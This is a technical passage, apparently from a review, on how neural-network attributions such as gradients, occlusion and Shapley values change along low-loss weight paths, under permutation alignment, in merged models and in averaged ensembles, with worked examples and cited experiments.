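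Suppose a loan classifier has two logits, i for approval and d for refusal, where i is income and d is debt. An applicant with i = 5 and d = 3 has an approval probability of 0.88. Adding 3t·d to both logits leaves this probability unchanged, but the gradient of the approval logit with respect to (i, d) becomes (1, 3t). Debt therefore appears irrelevant at t = 0, and at t = 1 it appears to favour approval three times as strongly as income does. The gradient of the approval probability is (0.105, −0.105) for every t.

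Changing only the last layer of a deep network can produce such a path. If zₖ = vₖ·h(x), where h(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, adding t·u to every vₖ adds t·u·h(x) to every logit. The path is straight, the loss is constant, and u can be as large as we like. Unlike in the income example, the attributions change even though the network's decisions do not.

Training leaves this part of the last layer undetermined. The derivative of the loss with respect to zₖ is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These derivatives sum to zero, so SGD without weight decay never changes the sum of the vectors vₖ. The vₖ in each network therefore share a component left over from its random starting weights. This may have contributed to the opposite attributions that Bensmail found in networks with different seeds. Lanzillotta and Hofmann also note that cross-entropy,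 the usual classification loss, allows such shifts, whereas squared error restricts them because it gives every output its own target.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered a pretrained VGG19 so that its probabilities stayed the same but heatmaps computed from its logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whatever the class. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could differ in this way without deliberate tampering.

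Explaining probabilities avoids the problem, but their gradient almost vanishes when the network is nearly certain. At p = 0.9999, it is only 0.0001 times the gradient of the log-odds. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small random effects of training can dominate such gradients. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient-based methods located the relevant image regions better when they explained logits. Taking the difference between two logits cancels g, and the gradient of that difference doesn't vanish when the network is certain. In the loan example, it is (1, −1) at every t. With many classes, subtracting the average logit also works.

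The next table shows which attributions change on the two kinds of path. "Realistic values" means that the method draws missing features from their true distribution given the known ones.

| Attribution | Weights orthogonal to the data | Same function added to every logit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of a logit | Changes | Changes |
| Gradient of a probability or logit difference | Changes | Constant |
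| Removal from a logit, zero reference | Changes | Changes |
| Removal from a probability or logit difference, zero reference | Changes | Constant |
| Removal from a logit, realistic values | Constant | Changes |
| Removal from a probability or logit difference, realistic values | Constant | Constant |

Even the gradient of the loss is guaranteed to stay the same only if the loss at every input stays exactly constant along the path. Srinivas and Fleuret show that, unless curvature is limited, adding a small, high-frequency wave to the loss can change its gradient greatly, much like the small tent described earlier.

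Logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image, which is puzzling if they are this arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that ordinary training makes the logits track how typical an image is of its class, although the labels alone don't require this. They tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 by adding training terms that strengthened or weakened this tendency. They then generated images by gradient ascent on each network's logits and labelled them with a separate classifier. The classifier recognised 59% of the images from the ordinary network, but only 16% of those from the network in which the tendency was weakened. The two networks' own accuracies were 78% and 75%, so a large change in what the gradients encode accompanied a small loss of accuracy.

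### Predictions can change at constant accuracy

The predictions on the data have stayed fixed so far, but they change along real low-loss paths, because the average loss can stay constant while the loss rises on some examples and falls on others. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, showed this on a path between two separately trained convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They started from points on the straight line between the networks and lowered the training loss from each point until they reached a low-loss region. Along the resulting path, accuracy stayed fairly constant, but the share of images on which the predicted class matched that of either end network changed, and the two ends remained distinct solutions.

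Distance in weight space did not explain the differences. Networks saved during a single training run made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart, while networks from different initialisations disagreed much more, especially on unfamiliar images. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, a measure of disagreement between predicted probabilities was 0.384 between separate runs and 0.153 within a run.

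With some attribution methods, the scores must change when the prediction does. Integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to the output minus the reference output, so a change of δ in this difference moves the list of n scores by a Euclidean distance of at least |δ|/√n. If a probability falls from 0.95 to 0.05 and the reference output stays the same, the scores of a model with six features must move by at least 0.37. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the minimum is 0.016, because the change can be spread over more scores. Input gradients have no such minimum, because changing a bias can alter the output without altering the gradient.

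### Networks that rely on a box

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, asked whether low-loss paths can connect networks that rely on different evidence. They added a 3-by-3-pixel box to CIFAR-10 images and set its position according to the image's class. Networks readily learn such simple cues, so one trained on these images can classify them by the box's position and largely ignore the picture. A network trained on the original images has to use the picture.

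Four versions of the test set show which evidence a network uses. The first has the boxes in the right places, the second has no boxes, and the third has each box at a random position. The fourth keeps each box but replaces the picture with one from a random class, so high accuracy on it means that the network relies on the box. Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same interventions, such as moving the box at random, leave the loss of both unchanged.

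For both ResNet-18 and VGG-13, it was easy to find quadratic curves with low loss between a network trained with boxes and one trained without them. Straight lines did not keep the loss low, even after permutation alignment. Along the curves, accuracy stayed high on the kind of data used to fit the curve, but not on the other test sets. The networks on a curve therefore respond differently to the box even where the loss is flat. Theory predicts that such curves exist. If the networks have a little spare capacity, a continuous zero-loss path connects any two zero-loss solutions, whatever evidence they use. One extra unit per layer is enough under the theorem's assumptions.

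Next, they fine-tuned the networks that relied on the box for 100 passes over images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box when one was present. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. If the box had predicted the class perfectly during the original training, even a small learning rate produced a barrier, because the network had learned nothing reusable about the pictures.

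This led to connectivity-based fine-tuning, which deliberately creates a barrier. One term in its training objective raises the loss, up to a limit, along the line back to the original network. Another brings the network's average internal response to images of each class with boxes closer to its average response to images of that class without them. The table compares the test accuracy (in per cent) of this method and others on CIFAR-10. The original training set had boxes in 60% of its images, and fine-tuning used 2,500 images without boxes.

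| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| All layers, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Last layer only | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Last layer, then all layers | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

On images without boxes, the accuracies of the networks in the first and last rows differ by only 1.6 points. Yet a misplaced box reduces the accuracy of one network to 23.6% and hardly affects the other. Testing both on ordinary photographs would give little reason to suspect this difference.

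The method worked less well on harder data. On CIFAR-100, with boxes in 90% of the original training images, the network still gave the class indicated by the box for 46% of the random pictures. The barrier term also mattered more on CIFAR-100. With boxes in 60% of images, removing the term reduced accuracy with random boxes from 36.4% to 17.5% on CIFAR-100, but only from 73.4% to 69.3% on CIFAR-10.

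Lubana and colleagues measured reliance by intervening on the images and did not compute attribution maps. Their results still apply directly to occlusion, because removing the box is the same as occluding it. In the first row of the table, removing the box lowers accuracy by 22.7 points, so it must change the prediction for at least 22.7% of images. Occlusion scores for the box must therefore be substantial on those images. The same does not necessarily hold for gradients and other methods.

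### What a missing straight path implies

From these results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two solutions are mechanistically dissimilar if they cannot be linearly connected, even after accounting for symmetries such as the order of hidden units. They prove a version for networks with one hidden layer whose outgoing weights are all equal and positive. On a straight path, each ReLU unit's contribution to the output is then a convex function of t. Convex functions can add up to a constant only if each is linear, so if the output stays constant along the path, no unit can switch on or off for any training example. Two networks that use features of different complexity have different patterns of active units, and reordering the units cannot make them match.

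This argument also implies that a zero-loss line between two solutions gives a straight attribution path for every training example, though the path can be long. In such a network, the input gradient is proportional to the sum of the active units' incoming weights, and this sum is linear in t if no unit switches on or off.

The converse of the conjecture, that linearly connected networks must use the same evidence, is false. In the example of the two incomes, a model with weights (2, 0) uses only the application form, and one with weights (0, 2) uses only the tax record. All models on the line between them, with weights (2 − 2t, 2t), give the same scores on the data. If we randomise the figures on the form, the first model fails and the second is unaffected, so they are mechanistically dissimilar. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions for linear models but expect them to be rare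 in practice, because SGD tends to learn all equally simple features together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, also warns that networks with no loss barrier between them may use different mechanisms.

A barrier is also imperfect evidence that two networks use different mechanisms. The search for the best order of hidden units is approximate, so it may miss a straight path that exists. The rescaling symmetry described earlier can also create barriers between copies that compute the same function, but Lubana and colleagues argue that SGD rarely reaches such copies.

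### Text classifiers with different strategies

The box is artificial, but networks can also end up with different strategies when only the random seed differs. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared 100 classifiers that all started from the pretrained language model BERT and had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models sometimes use a shortcut, answering yes whenever the two sentences share their words. "The pilot called the nurse" has the same words as "The nurse called the pilot" but does not follow from it.

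The researchers measured barriers on the straight lines between these classifiers and found two clusters, with low barriers within each and higher ones between them. On ordinary test examples, average accuracy was 84.4% in the larger cluster and 83.9% in the smaller one. On examples where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, average accuracy was 30.1% in the larger cluster and 9.6% in the smaller one. An alignment algorithm found no reordering of units that removed the barriers.

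They also fitted curved paths between classifiers from different clusters. The loss on ordinary examples stayed nearly constant along these curves, but the loss on the shortcut examples peaked partway. This directly measured how behaviour changes on a low-loss path, again without attributions.

The link between barriers and strategies is less certain. In a second task, detecting duplicate questions, the two clusters differed by 7 standard deviations on ordinary examples and by only 2.4 on examples designed to expose shortcuts. Differences in the models' general quality may therefore explain part of the clustering. RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining, had barriers of about the same size but no clear clusters.

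A change of strategy might not even appear in the attributions. A classifier that ignores word order and one that uses it may both depend heavily on "nurse", "called" and "pilot", and give these words similar scores. Scores for single words cannot show that one of the classifiers also uses word order to tell who called whom.

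## Attributions on the straight line between two networks

The networks on the straight line between two trained solutions range from useless to slightly better than either end, depending on how the two solutions are related. A limited literature search found no study that computes attributions for these networks, or for merged models, which also come from combining weights. The closest match, *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020), adds a penalty during fine-tuning to keep a compressed network's attribution maps close to those of the original network, with partial success. Attributions on the line must therefore be inferred from measurements of the networks' features and outputs.

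### Variance collapse at the midpoint

The network halfway between two independently trained networks is often no more accurate than random guessing, partly because its activations hardly vary from one input to the next. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) calls this variance collapse and explains it by considering a single hidden unit.

Let X₁ and X₂ be the values that enter a first-layer unit in the two networks, before the activation function. The same unit in a network on the line receives (1 − t)X₁ + tX₂. If X₁ and X₂ have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ across inputs, the variance at the midpoint is

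(0.5 + 0.5ρ) · σ².

Even after permutation alignment, the correlation is typically about 0.4, so the variance falls by 30%. If the units were uncorrelated, it would fall by half. The calculation doesn't extend rigorously to deeper layers, but Jordan and colleagues found that the losses build up with depth. In a 35-layer network trained on MNIST, the variance was almost zero by the final layer. In the last layers of a VGG network and a ResNet50, it was less than a tenth of its normal value. All of these networks had aligned units, and the collapse seemed worse without alignment.

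A drop in activation variance can distort attributions for reasons unrelated to the evidence in the input. Suppose a ReLU unit receives normally distributed values and switches on when they are more than one standard deviation above their mean. It is on for 16% of inputs. If the variance falls to a tenth and the threshold doesn't change, the unit is on for only 0.08% of inputs and passes no gradient for the rest. Another unit, with a threshold well below the mean, would be on for almost every input. Once each unit in a layer is either always on or always off, the layer acts as the same linear map for every input. If this happened in every layer, all images would get the same input gradient.

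The attributions may also become very small, because the logits barely respond to the image. Normalising the maps for display would hide this, and a network performing at chance could appear to rely on evidence in the image. A large change in the attributions in the middle of such a line may therefore reflect only this damage to the network.

### Rescaling and batch normalisation

The remedy that Jordan and colleagues propose, also called REPAIR, rescales and shifts the values entering each chosen unit until they satisfy

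E[Xₜ] = (1 − t)·E[X₁] + t·E[X₂],

std(Xₜ) = (1 − t)·std(X₁) + t·std(X₂).

For a first-layer unit with a correlation of 0.4, the scaling factor at the midpoint is 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. In deeper layers, a pass over about 5,000 training examples provides the necessary statistics. The table shows test accuracy, in per cent, halfway between aligned networks.

| Network and data | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
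|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet20, 8 times the usual width, batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 94.4 |
| ResNet20, 8 times the usual width, layer normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | below 1 | 56.5 |

The ResNet18 networks at the ends are 95.5% accurate, so the rescaled midpoint is nearly as good. On ImageNet, it is still about 20 points less accurate than the ends, so attributions at the midpoint would describe a much worse model.

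The two ResNet20 rows differ because of how the normalisation layers work after training. Batch normalisation then computes γ(z − m)/s + b for each channel, where m and s are a stored mean and standard deviation. If these are interpolated from the two ends, s is too large for the midpoint network, whose activations vary less. The output is therefore too small, and the error carries into the next layer. Layer normalisation computes its statistics from each input, which probably stops this shrinkage from building up. Jordan and colleagues use this difference to explain why earlier work found a large barrier between ordinary ResNets even after careful alignment, while *Git Re-Basin*, whose networks used layer normalisation, found none between wide ones.

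Outdated statistics distort input gradients directly, because the chain rule multiplies the gradients by γ/s in every such layer. If s were too large by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten layers, the gradient would shrink to about a sixth of its corrected size. In practice the error differs between channels, so the gradient's direction changes too, and normalising the finished map can't correct this.

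In networks with batch normalisation after every convolution, recomputing the statistics is equivalent to rescaling the outputs of the convolutions. For ResNet50, this alone raises the midpoint accuracy to 53.2%. Rescaling the outputs of the residual blocks as well gives the 56.5% in the table.

An experiment on attributions should recompute the statistics from the same examples at every t, and then freeze them. If the layers used the statistics of the current batch instead, an image's attributions would depend on the other images in that batch.

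The rescaled networks are no longer on the straight line, because the scaling factors amount to a change in the weights. Rescaling has no effect at t = 0 and t = 1, so the attributions at the ends stay the same.

### Matching the hidden units

Weight matching, the fastest permutation alignment method in *Git Re-Basin*, searches for the reordering π of the second network's hidden units that minimises the distance between the two networks' weights, ‖θ₁ − π(θ₂)‖². Reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next, so the best order for each layer depends on its neighbours. Finding the best combination of orders is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

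The algorithm therefore improves the pairing of units one layer at a time. It scores every pair of units, one from each network, by how well their incoming and outgoing weights match. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, moves to another layer, and repeats until no pairing changes. This takes between seconds and a few minutes and needs no data. A second method, activation matching, pairs units that respond similarly to the training examples. A third searches for a reordering of the units that lowers the loss at the midpoint between the networks. It gives the lowest barriers but takes far more computation.

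A network with one hidden layer shows why the pairing matters for attributions. Let unit i have incoming weights wᵢ and outgoing weight vᵢ in the first network, and wᵢ′ and vᵢ′ in the reordered second network. For an input that keeps all units on along the line, the input gradient is the sum of vᵢ(t)·wᵢ(t) over all units. Multiplying this out gives

A(t) − [(1 − t)A(0) + tA(1)] = −t(1 − t) · Σᵢ (vᵢ′ − vᵢ)(wᵢ′ − wᵢ).

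The pairing of units affects the right-hand side, which compares paired units, but not the gradients at the ends, A(0) and A(1), each of which is a sum over the units of one network. The right-hand side has length at most D²/8, where D is the distance between the two sets of weights. Weight matching minimises D, so in this simple case it also minimises an upper bound on the largest departure.

For example, suppose the first network computes relu(x₁) + 3relu(x₂), and the second computes 2relu(x₁) + 2relu(x₂) but stores its units in the opposite order. For positive inputs, the gradients at the two ends of the line are (1, 3) and (2, 2), whether or not the units are aligned.

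| | Gradient at the midpoint | Length of the attribution path |
|---|---|---|
| Without alignment | (2, 2) | 1.77 |
| With alignment | (1.5, 2.5) | 1.41 |

Alignment removes the detour, and the length falls to the endpoint gap, the lowest possible value.

The result of weight matching can depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the layers, which is random. Two runs may then produce different attribution paths between the same two networks, so it would be worth repeating the alignment. With more than two networks, aligning network C separately with A and with B may produce two different copies of C, in which case the three lines don't form a triangle. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, avoids this by aligning a whole collection at once, without using any one network as the reference. Weight matching is still in use. For example, *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) applies it to trained networks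 before using them to train a model that generates new weights.

Alignment doesn't always remove the barrier. In *Git Re-Basin*, for example, it reduced the barrier on ImageNet by 67%. A barrier remained between CIFAR-10 networks of the usual width and between networks from early in training. The paper also constructs two solutions that no reordering can connect without a barrier. Where a barrier remains, the attributions in the middle of the line still describe a network whose performance has degraded.

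### Features between connected networks

When the line does keep the loss low, the networks on it have a surprisingly simple structure. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, compared the internal features of these networks with those at the ends. Let h(x; θ) be the activations of one layer for an input x. They define layerwise linear feature connectivity as the property that, for every layer and every t, there is a number c > 0 with

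c · h(x; θ(t)) = (1 − t) · h(x; θ₁) + t · h(x; θ₂).

In other words, averaging the weights gives roughly the same features as averaging the features of the two networks, up to a scaling factor.

They tested this on two kinds of linearly connected pairs. Networks in the first kind shared their initial weights and usually some early training. The shared training was 5 of 160 passes over the data for VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and 14 of 90 for ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet. Small fully connected networks for MNIST needed only the same initial weights. Networks in the second kind were trained independently and then aligned by permutation. These were fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ResNet-20 networks 32 times as wide as usual.

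For each test image, Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the two sides of the equation at t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The similarity was close to 1 in nearly all layers, and the factor c was usually close to 1 as well. The two end networks had clearly different features, so the result is not trivial. Independently trained networks without alignment did much worse on the same test.

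Two conditions together imply the property, with c = 1. First, averaging the inputs to a ReLU must have the same effect as averaging its outputs. This is true if the unit is on in both networks or off in both. Second, the weights W of each layer and the features H that enter it must satisfy

(W₂ − W₁)(H₂ − H₁) = 0.

The networks may differ in both weights and features, but the weight differences must have no effect on the feature differences. Zhou and colleagues found that both conditions held approximately in connected networks. They suggest this is why alignment works, since weight matching makes the weight differences small and activation matching makes the feature differences small.

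The features were similar enough to be partly interchangeable. Zhou and colleagues fed the features from the early layers of one VGG-16 network into the later layers of another that had shared its early training. The original networks had test errors of 6.9% and 7.1%, and the combined network had an error between 6.9% and 11.8%, depending on where they were joined.

If the property holds exactly at the output layer, every network on the line correctly classifies all images that both endpoint networks classify correctly. The class to explain then stays the same for most test images, which removes one common cause of attribution changes.

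### Do the attributions interpolate too?

For removal-based methods, attributions on such a line are also approximately averages of those at the ends if the outputs interpolate on every input that the method evaluates. If each of these outputs is within ε of the interpolated value, then every occlusion score and Shapley value is within 2ε of the straight interpolation between its values at the two ends, by the earlier bound for models with similar outputs.

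However, Zhou and colleagues measured features only on ordinary test images. Occlusion and Shapley values also need outputs for images with missing parts, and the networks may not interpolate on those images.

The measure can miss some errors even on ordinary images. A cosine similarity of 0.99 allows an error of 14% of the vector's length. Cosine similarity also ignores the factor c, which may differ between inputs. Suppose the interpolated logits are 10 for the complete image and 4 when a patch is covered, so the patch should get a score of 6. If c is 1.1 for the complete image and 1 for the covered one, the network's actual logits are 9.1 and 4, and the score is 5.1. If c were the same for all inputs, it would only rescale the scores.

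The conclusion also applies only to logits. If the difference between two logits is 4 at one end and 0 at the other, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.50. At the midpoint the difference is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88, while the average of the two probabilities is 0.74.

Layerwise linear feature connectivity does not guarantee that the input gradient at the midpoint equals the average of the end gradients, because gradients depend on how the output changes around the input. The duplicated income figures from the previous section show this. Suppose a network computes v·(w·x), and both entries of x are the applicant's income. Along the line, v goes from 1 to 2 and w from (1, 1) to (5, −3). For every applicant in the data, w·x stays the same and the output rises linearly, so layerwise linear feature connectivity holds exactly, with c = 1. But the gradient at the midpoint is (4.5, −1.5),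 while the average of the end gradients is (5.5, −2.5). Occlusion with a zero reference also differs from the average. For an income of 50,000 dollars, the first entry scores 22.5 at the midpoint, while its end scores average 27.5.

The gradients interpolate if the features and outputs interpolate exactly for all inputs in a small region around x, including inputs unlike any in the data. If the match is only approximate, the functions must also be smooth, and the earlier bound on gradients then limits the error. Measurements on test images can't establish either condition. For integrated gradients, the same conditions would have to hold along the whole line from the reference input to x.

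The measured features are most informative for Grad-CAM, because it uses them directly. A ResNet averages its last convolutional maps over all positions and passes the result through one linear layer, so the weights αₖ come from that layer and change linearly with t. If the maps Aᵏ also interpolate, with c = 1, then Σₖ αₖAᵏ is a quadratic function of t at each position. Its sum over all positions equals the logit without its bias. So if the logits interpolate, the sum does too, and any departure from interpolation in the map only moves importance between parts of the image. This holds before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero.

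### Drift in merged models

Model merging often starts with several copies of one pretrained network, each fine-tuned for a different task. The simplest form, task arithmetic, adds a multiple of each copy's weight change to the pretrained weights. On the line from a fine-tuned copy, or expert, to the merged model, only the expert's weights were reached by training. Recent studies have measured how features and predictions change between the expert and the merged model.

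*FEATCAL* (2026) examines eight image classifiers fine-tuned from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On photographs of cars, the final features of the merged model had an average cosine similarity of only 0.60 with those of the classifier fine-tuned for that task. At each layer, the difference comes partly from the layer's own changed weights and partly from differences in earlier layers. Adjusting the merged weights layer by layer, from input to output, raised the similarity to 0.84.

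Predictions can change just as much. In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) started with an expert for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and gradually added the weight changes of seven other experts. Accuracy on SVHN fell from 97.6% to 41.0%, so the predicted class must have changed for at least 56.6% of the images. For these images, an explanation of the expert's prediction does not explain the merged model's prediction.

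Combining weights does not always cause this drop. Ramesh and colleagues also adapted the seven other experts beforehand by training them to keep their predictions on their own tasks and to match the pretrained model on the other tasks. Adding their weight changes then left the SVHN expert with 94.9% accuracy.

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, asked whether a derivative can predict such changes before anyone builds the merged model. For a small step from θ in the direction τ, the logits z change by approximately

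z(x; θ + sτ) − z(x; θ) ≈ s · ∂z/∂θ · τ.

They tested this on CLIP classifiers for six tasks by adding a fifth of one expert's weight change to another expert. The predicted and actual changes in the logits had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 when the derivative was taken at the expert that receives the change, and 0.12 when it was taken at the pretrained network.

The failure at the pretrained network came mostly from moving back along the expert's own fine-tuning, not from the distance moved. Derivatives taken after a random step of the same length away from the expert worked almost as well as those at the expert itself, with a similarity of 0.945. During fine-tuning, the derivative had turned by more than 45° after about 20 steps and settled by step 50, when the weights had covered only a fifth of their final distance.

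This is a reason not to treat a fine-tuned network as linear in its weights around the pretrained network. That approximation would make attribution paths straight, but in these image models it does not even predict the logits. The problem was smaller in preliminary tests on language models. For Pythia-1.4B, the similarity was about 0.54 at the pretrained network and at least 0.97 at the receiving model.

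Over the whole distance to a merged model, even the derivative at the expert gave a similarity of only 0.67 to 0.79, depending on the merging method. If the logits changed linearly along the line, the similarity would be 1, so they must follow a curve, unlike the nearly linear outputs that Zhou and colleagues found between networks trained for the same task. The curve seems gentle, because derivatives at two points along the line raised the similarity to between 0.96 and 0.99.

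The same approach could predict attributions. For occlusion, the attribution would be the predicted logit with the feature minus the predicted logit without it. For input gradients, it would be the derivative of the predicted logit with respect to the input, which involves the same mixed derivative as the formula for the speed of an attribution path. Hidekel and Raviv tested only the logits of unaltered inputs, so the accuracy of these attribution predictions is unknown.

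## Averaging attributions over connected or nearby weights

Two separately trained networks often give very different attributions for the same input, but averages over many such networks differ much less. The averaged networks can also come from a low-loss curve between two solutions or from small random steps around one, so they don't all need separate training. Ley and colleagues tried both methods, and their study is probably the closest that published work has come to measuring attributions along a curve.

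### Averaging attributions, outputs or weights

With M networks whose weights are θ₁, …, θ_M, there are three things to average:

- the attributions, which gives (1/M)·Σ a(x; θᵢ);
- the outputs, which gives an ensemble with output (1/M)·Σ f(x; θᵢ), whose attributions can then be computed;
- the weights, which gives one network with weights (1/M)·Σ θᵢ, whose attributions can also be computed.

Suppose two networks both compute v·(w·x). One has v = 1 and w = (4, 0), so its input gradient is (4, 0). The other has v = 3 and w = (0, 2), so its gradient is (0, 6).

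| Averaged quantity | Input gradient | Top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | (2, 3) | x₂ |
| Outputs | (2, 3) | x₂ |
| Weights: v = 2, w = (2, 1) | (4, 2) | x₁ |

Averaging the attributions of several networks gives the same result as computing attributions for their averaged output if the method is linear in the output, as input gradients and occlusion are. The results can differ if the method takes absolute values before averaging. For example, gradients of (−2, 1) and (2, 1) average to (0, 1), which ranks the second feature higher, but their absolute values average to (2, 1), which ranks the first higher.

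The average of the networks' attributions also differs from the ensemble's attribution if the ensemble averages probabilities while the individual attributions are computed for logits. Suppose one network gives an approval probability of 0.99 and its log-odds have the gradient (1, 0), while another gives 0.5 with the gradient (0, 1). The average of these gradients is (0.5, 0.5). The gradient of the average probability is about (0.005, 0.125), because the chain rule multiplies each network's gradient by p(1 − p), which is so small for the more confident network that it has almost no influence on the result.

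Averaging weights gives a different result because attributions are not linear in the weights. If the attributions are smooth in the weights and the networks lie close to their average θ̄, a Taylor expansion gives

(1/M)·Σᵢ a(x; θᵢ) ≈ a(x; θ̄) + ½·Σₖₗ Cₖₗ · ∂²a/∂θₖ∂θₗ,

where Cₖₗ is the covariance of weights k and l across the networks. The first-order terms cancel. In the example, the correction is exactly (−2, 1), the covariance of v and w. If all the networks were ten times closer to θ̄, it would be a hundred times smaller.

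Averaging the weights of two networks gives the midpoint of the straight path between them, so averaging works only where that path has low loss. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) found that averaging the weights of several models lowered accuracy in every experiment, although aligning the models first helped. Models that share part of their training usually keep their accuracy when averaged, according to *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025). Averaging can even improve such models. In one test in *Model soups* (2022), averaging the weights of three fine-tuned image classifiers with ImageNet accuracies of 76.4%, 78.8% and 79.1% produced a network with 80.2% accuracy.

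### How many networks an average needs

If the attributions of two single networks have a typical cosine similarity of c, the averages over two separate groups of M independent networks have a similarity of about

Mc / (1 + (M − 1)c).

For the ResNet18 networks that Woerl and colleagues trained on Imagenette, the estimate for input gradients was c = 0.24. Two averages, each over 10 such networks, would have a similarity of 0.76, and reaching 0.90 would take about 29 networks per group. An ensemble's average therefore still depends on which networks happen to be in it. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) makes the same point about predictions, showing that two ensembles of near-optimal models can still disagree on the same case.

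Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, propose averaging attributions without building an ensemble for prediction. Their method, DASH, trains M models with different seeds, computes each feature's average absolute Shapley value over a dataset, and then averages these values over the models. The deployed model stays the same. (Whether the result explains that model is a separate question.) To put two features in the right order, they recommend

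M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ²

models, where Δ is the true difference between the two features' average importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. Under a normal approximation, this leaves a 5% chance of the wrong order. If Δ is a third of σ, the formula gives 25 models.

One experiment tested 25 models on synthetic data with groups of correlated features. At a correlation of 0.9, pairs of features changed order between repetitions 18.7% of the time for single models and 3.7% of the time with averaging. Recomputing a single model's Shapley values on resampled data left the rate at 18.8%, so the instability came from the models, not from estimating the values.

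Caraker and colleagues also prove that when equally good models rank two correlated features in opposite orders, no ranking can match every model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair of features. DASH gives up the last property and reports a tie. But with a finite number of models, one feature will usually come out slightly ahead by chance even if the two are equally important. Δ is then zero, so no number of models is enough to order them reliably. The proof of exact ties assumes that each correlated feature dominates in the same number of models in the ensemble. In practice, the method needs a rule for when to call a difference a tie.

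All this assumes independently trained networks. If the scores of any two networks in the average have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the averaged score is

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M],

where σ² is now the variance of a single network's score. It never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, an average over 50 networks has a variance of 0.51σ², slightly more than an average over two independent ones. Networks from one curve or one neighbourhood are cheap to produce, but they are unlikely to be independent.

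### Ensembles from curves

Ley and colleagues wanted two ensembles, each built from n separately trained networks, to agree as closely as possible in their explanations. They trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 16 ReLU units. Networks trained on the same dataset differed only in their initial weights and saw the training examples in the same order. Training used no weight decay or dropout, either of which might have made the explanations less varied, so averaging could help less for networks trained with weight decay.

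They compared four kinds of ensemble. Plain ensembles combine the n networks directly. For curve ensembles, they grouped the networks into n/2 pairs, connected each pair by a quadratic Bezier curve, and combined networks from uniformly random positions t on these curves. For noise ensembles, they made 50 copies of each network, or 100 for the home-equity data (HELOC), and added Gaussian noise to the first layer of each copy. The fourth kind adds this noise to networks sampled from the curves.

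For each kind and size of ensemble, they built 50 from non-overlapping sets of networks and compared all 1,225 pairs. The attribution methods were input gradients, SmoothGrad and DeepSHAP. The table shows the average signed-set agreement (the same top five features with the same signs) for ensembles built from four networks.

| Method and dataset | Single networks | Plain | Curves | Noise | Curves and noise |
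|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, HELOC | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad, German Credit | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| SmoothGrad, Adult | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad, Default Credit | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| SmoothGrad, Give Me Some Credit | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| DeepSHAP, HELOC | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| DeepSHAP, German Credit | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
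| DeepSHAP, Adult | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| DeepSHAP, Default Credit | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| DeepSHAP, Give Me Some Credit | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Curves improved on plain ensembles in eight of the ten rows. The clear exception is DeepSHAP on German Credit, where agreement fell from 0.27 to 0.22. Agreement also fell slightly for DeepSHAP on Give Me Some Credit, although Ley and colleagues call German Credit the only exception. DeepSHAP results are noisier than the others because they cover only 100 test cases per dataset. Agreement varied widely between cases, with standard deviations of about 0.2 for most HELOC ensembles.

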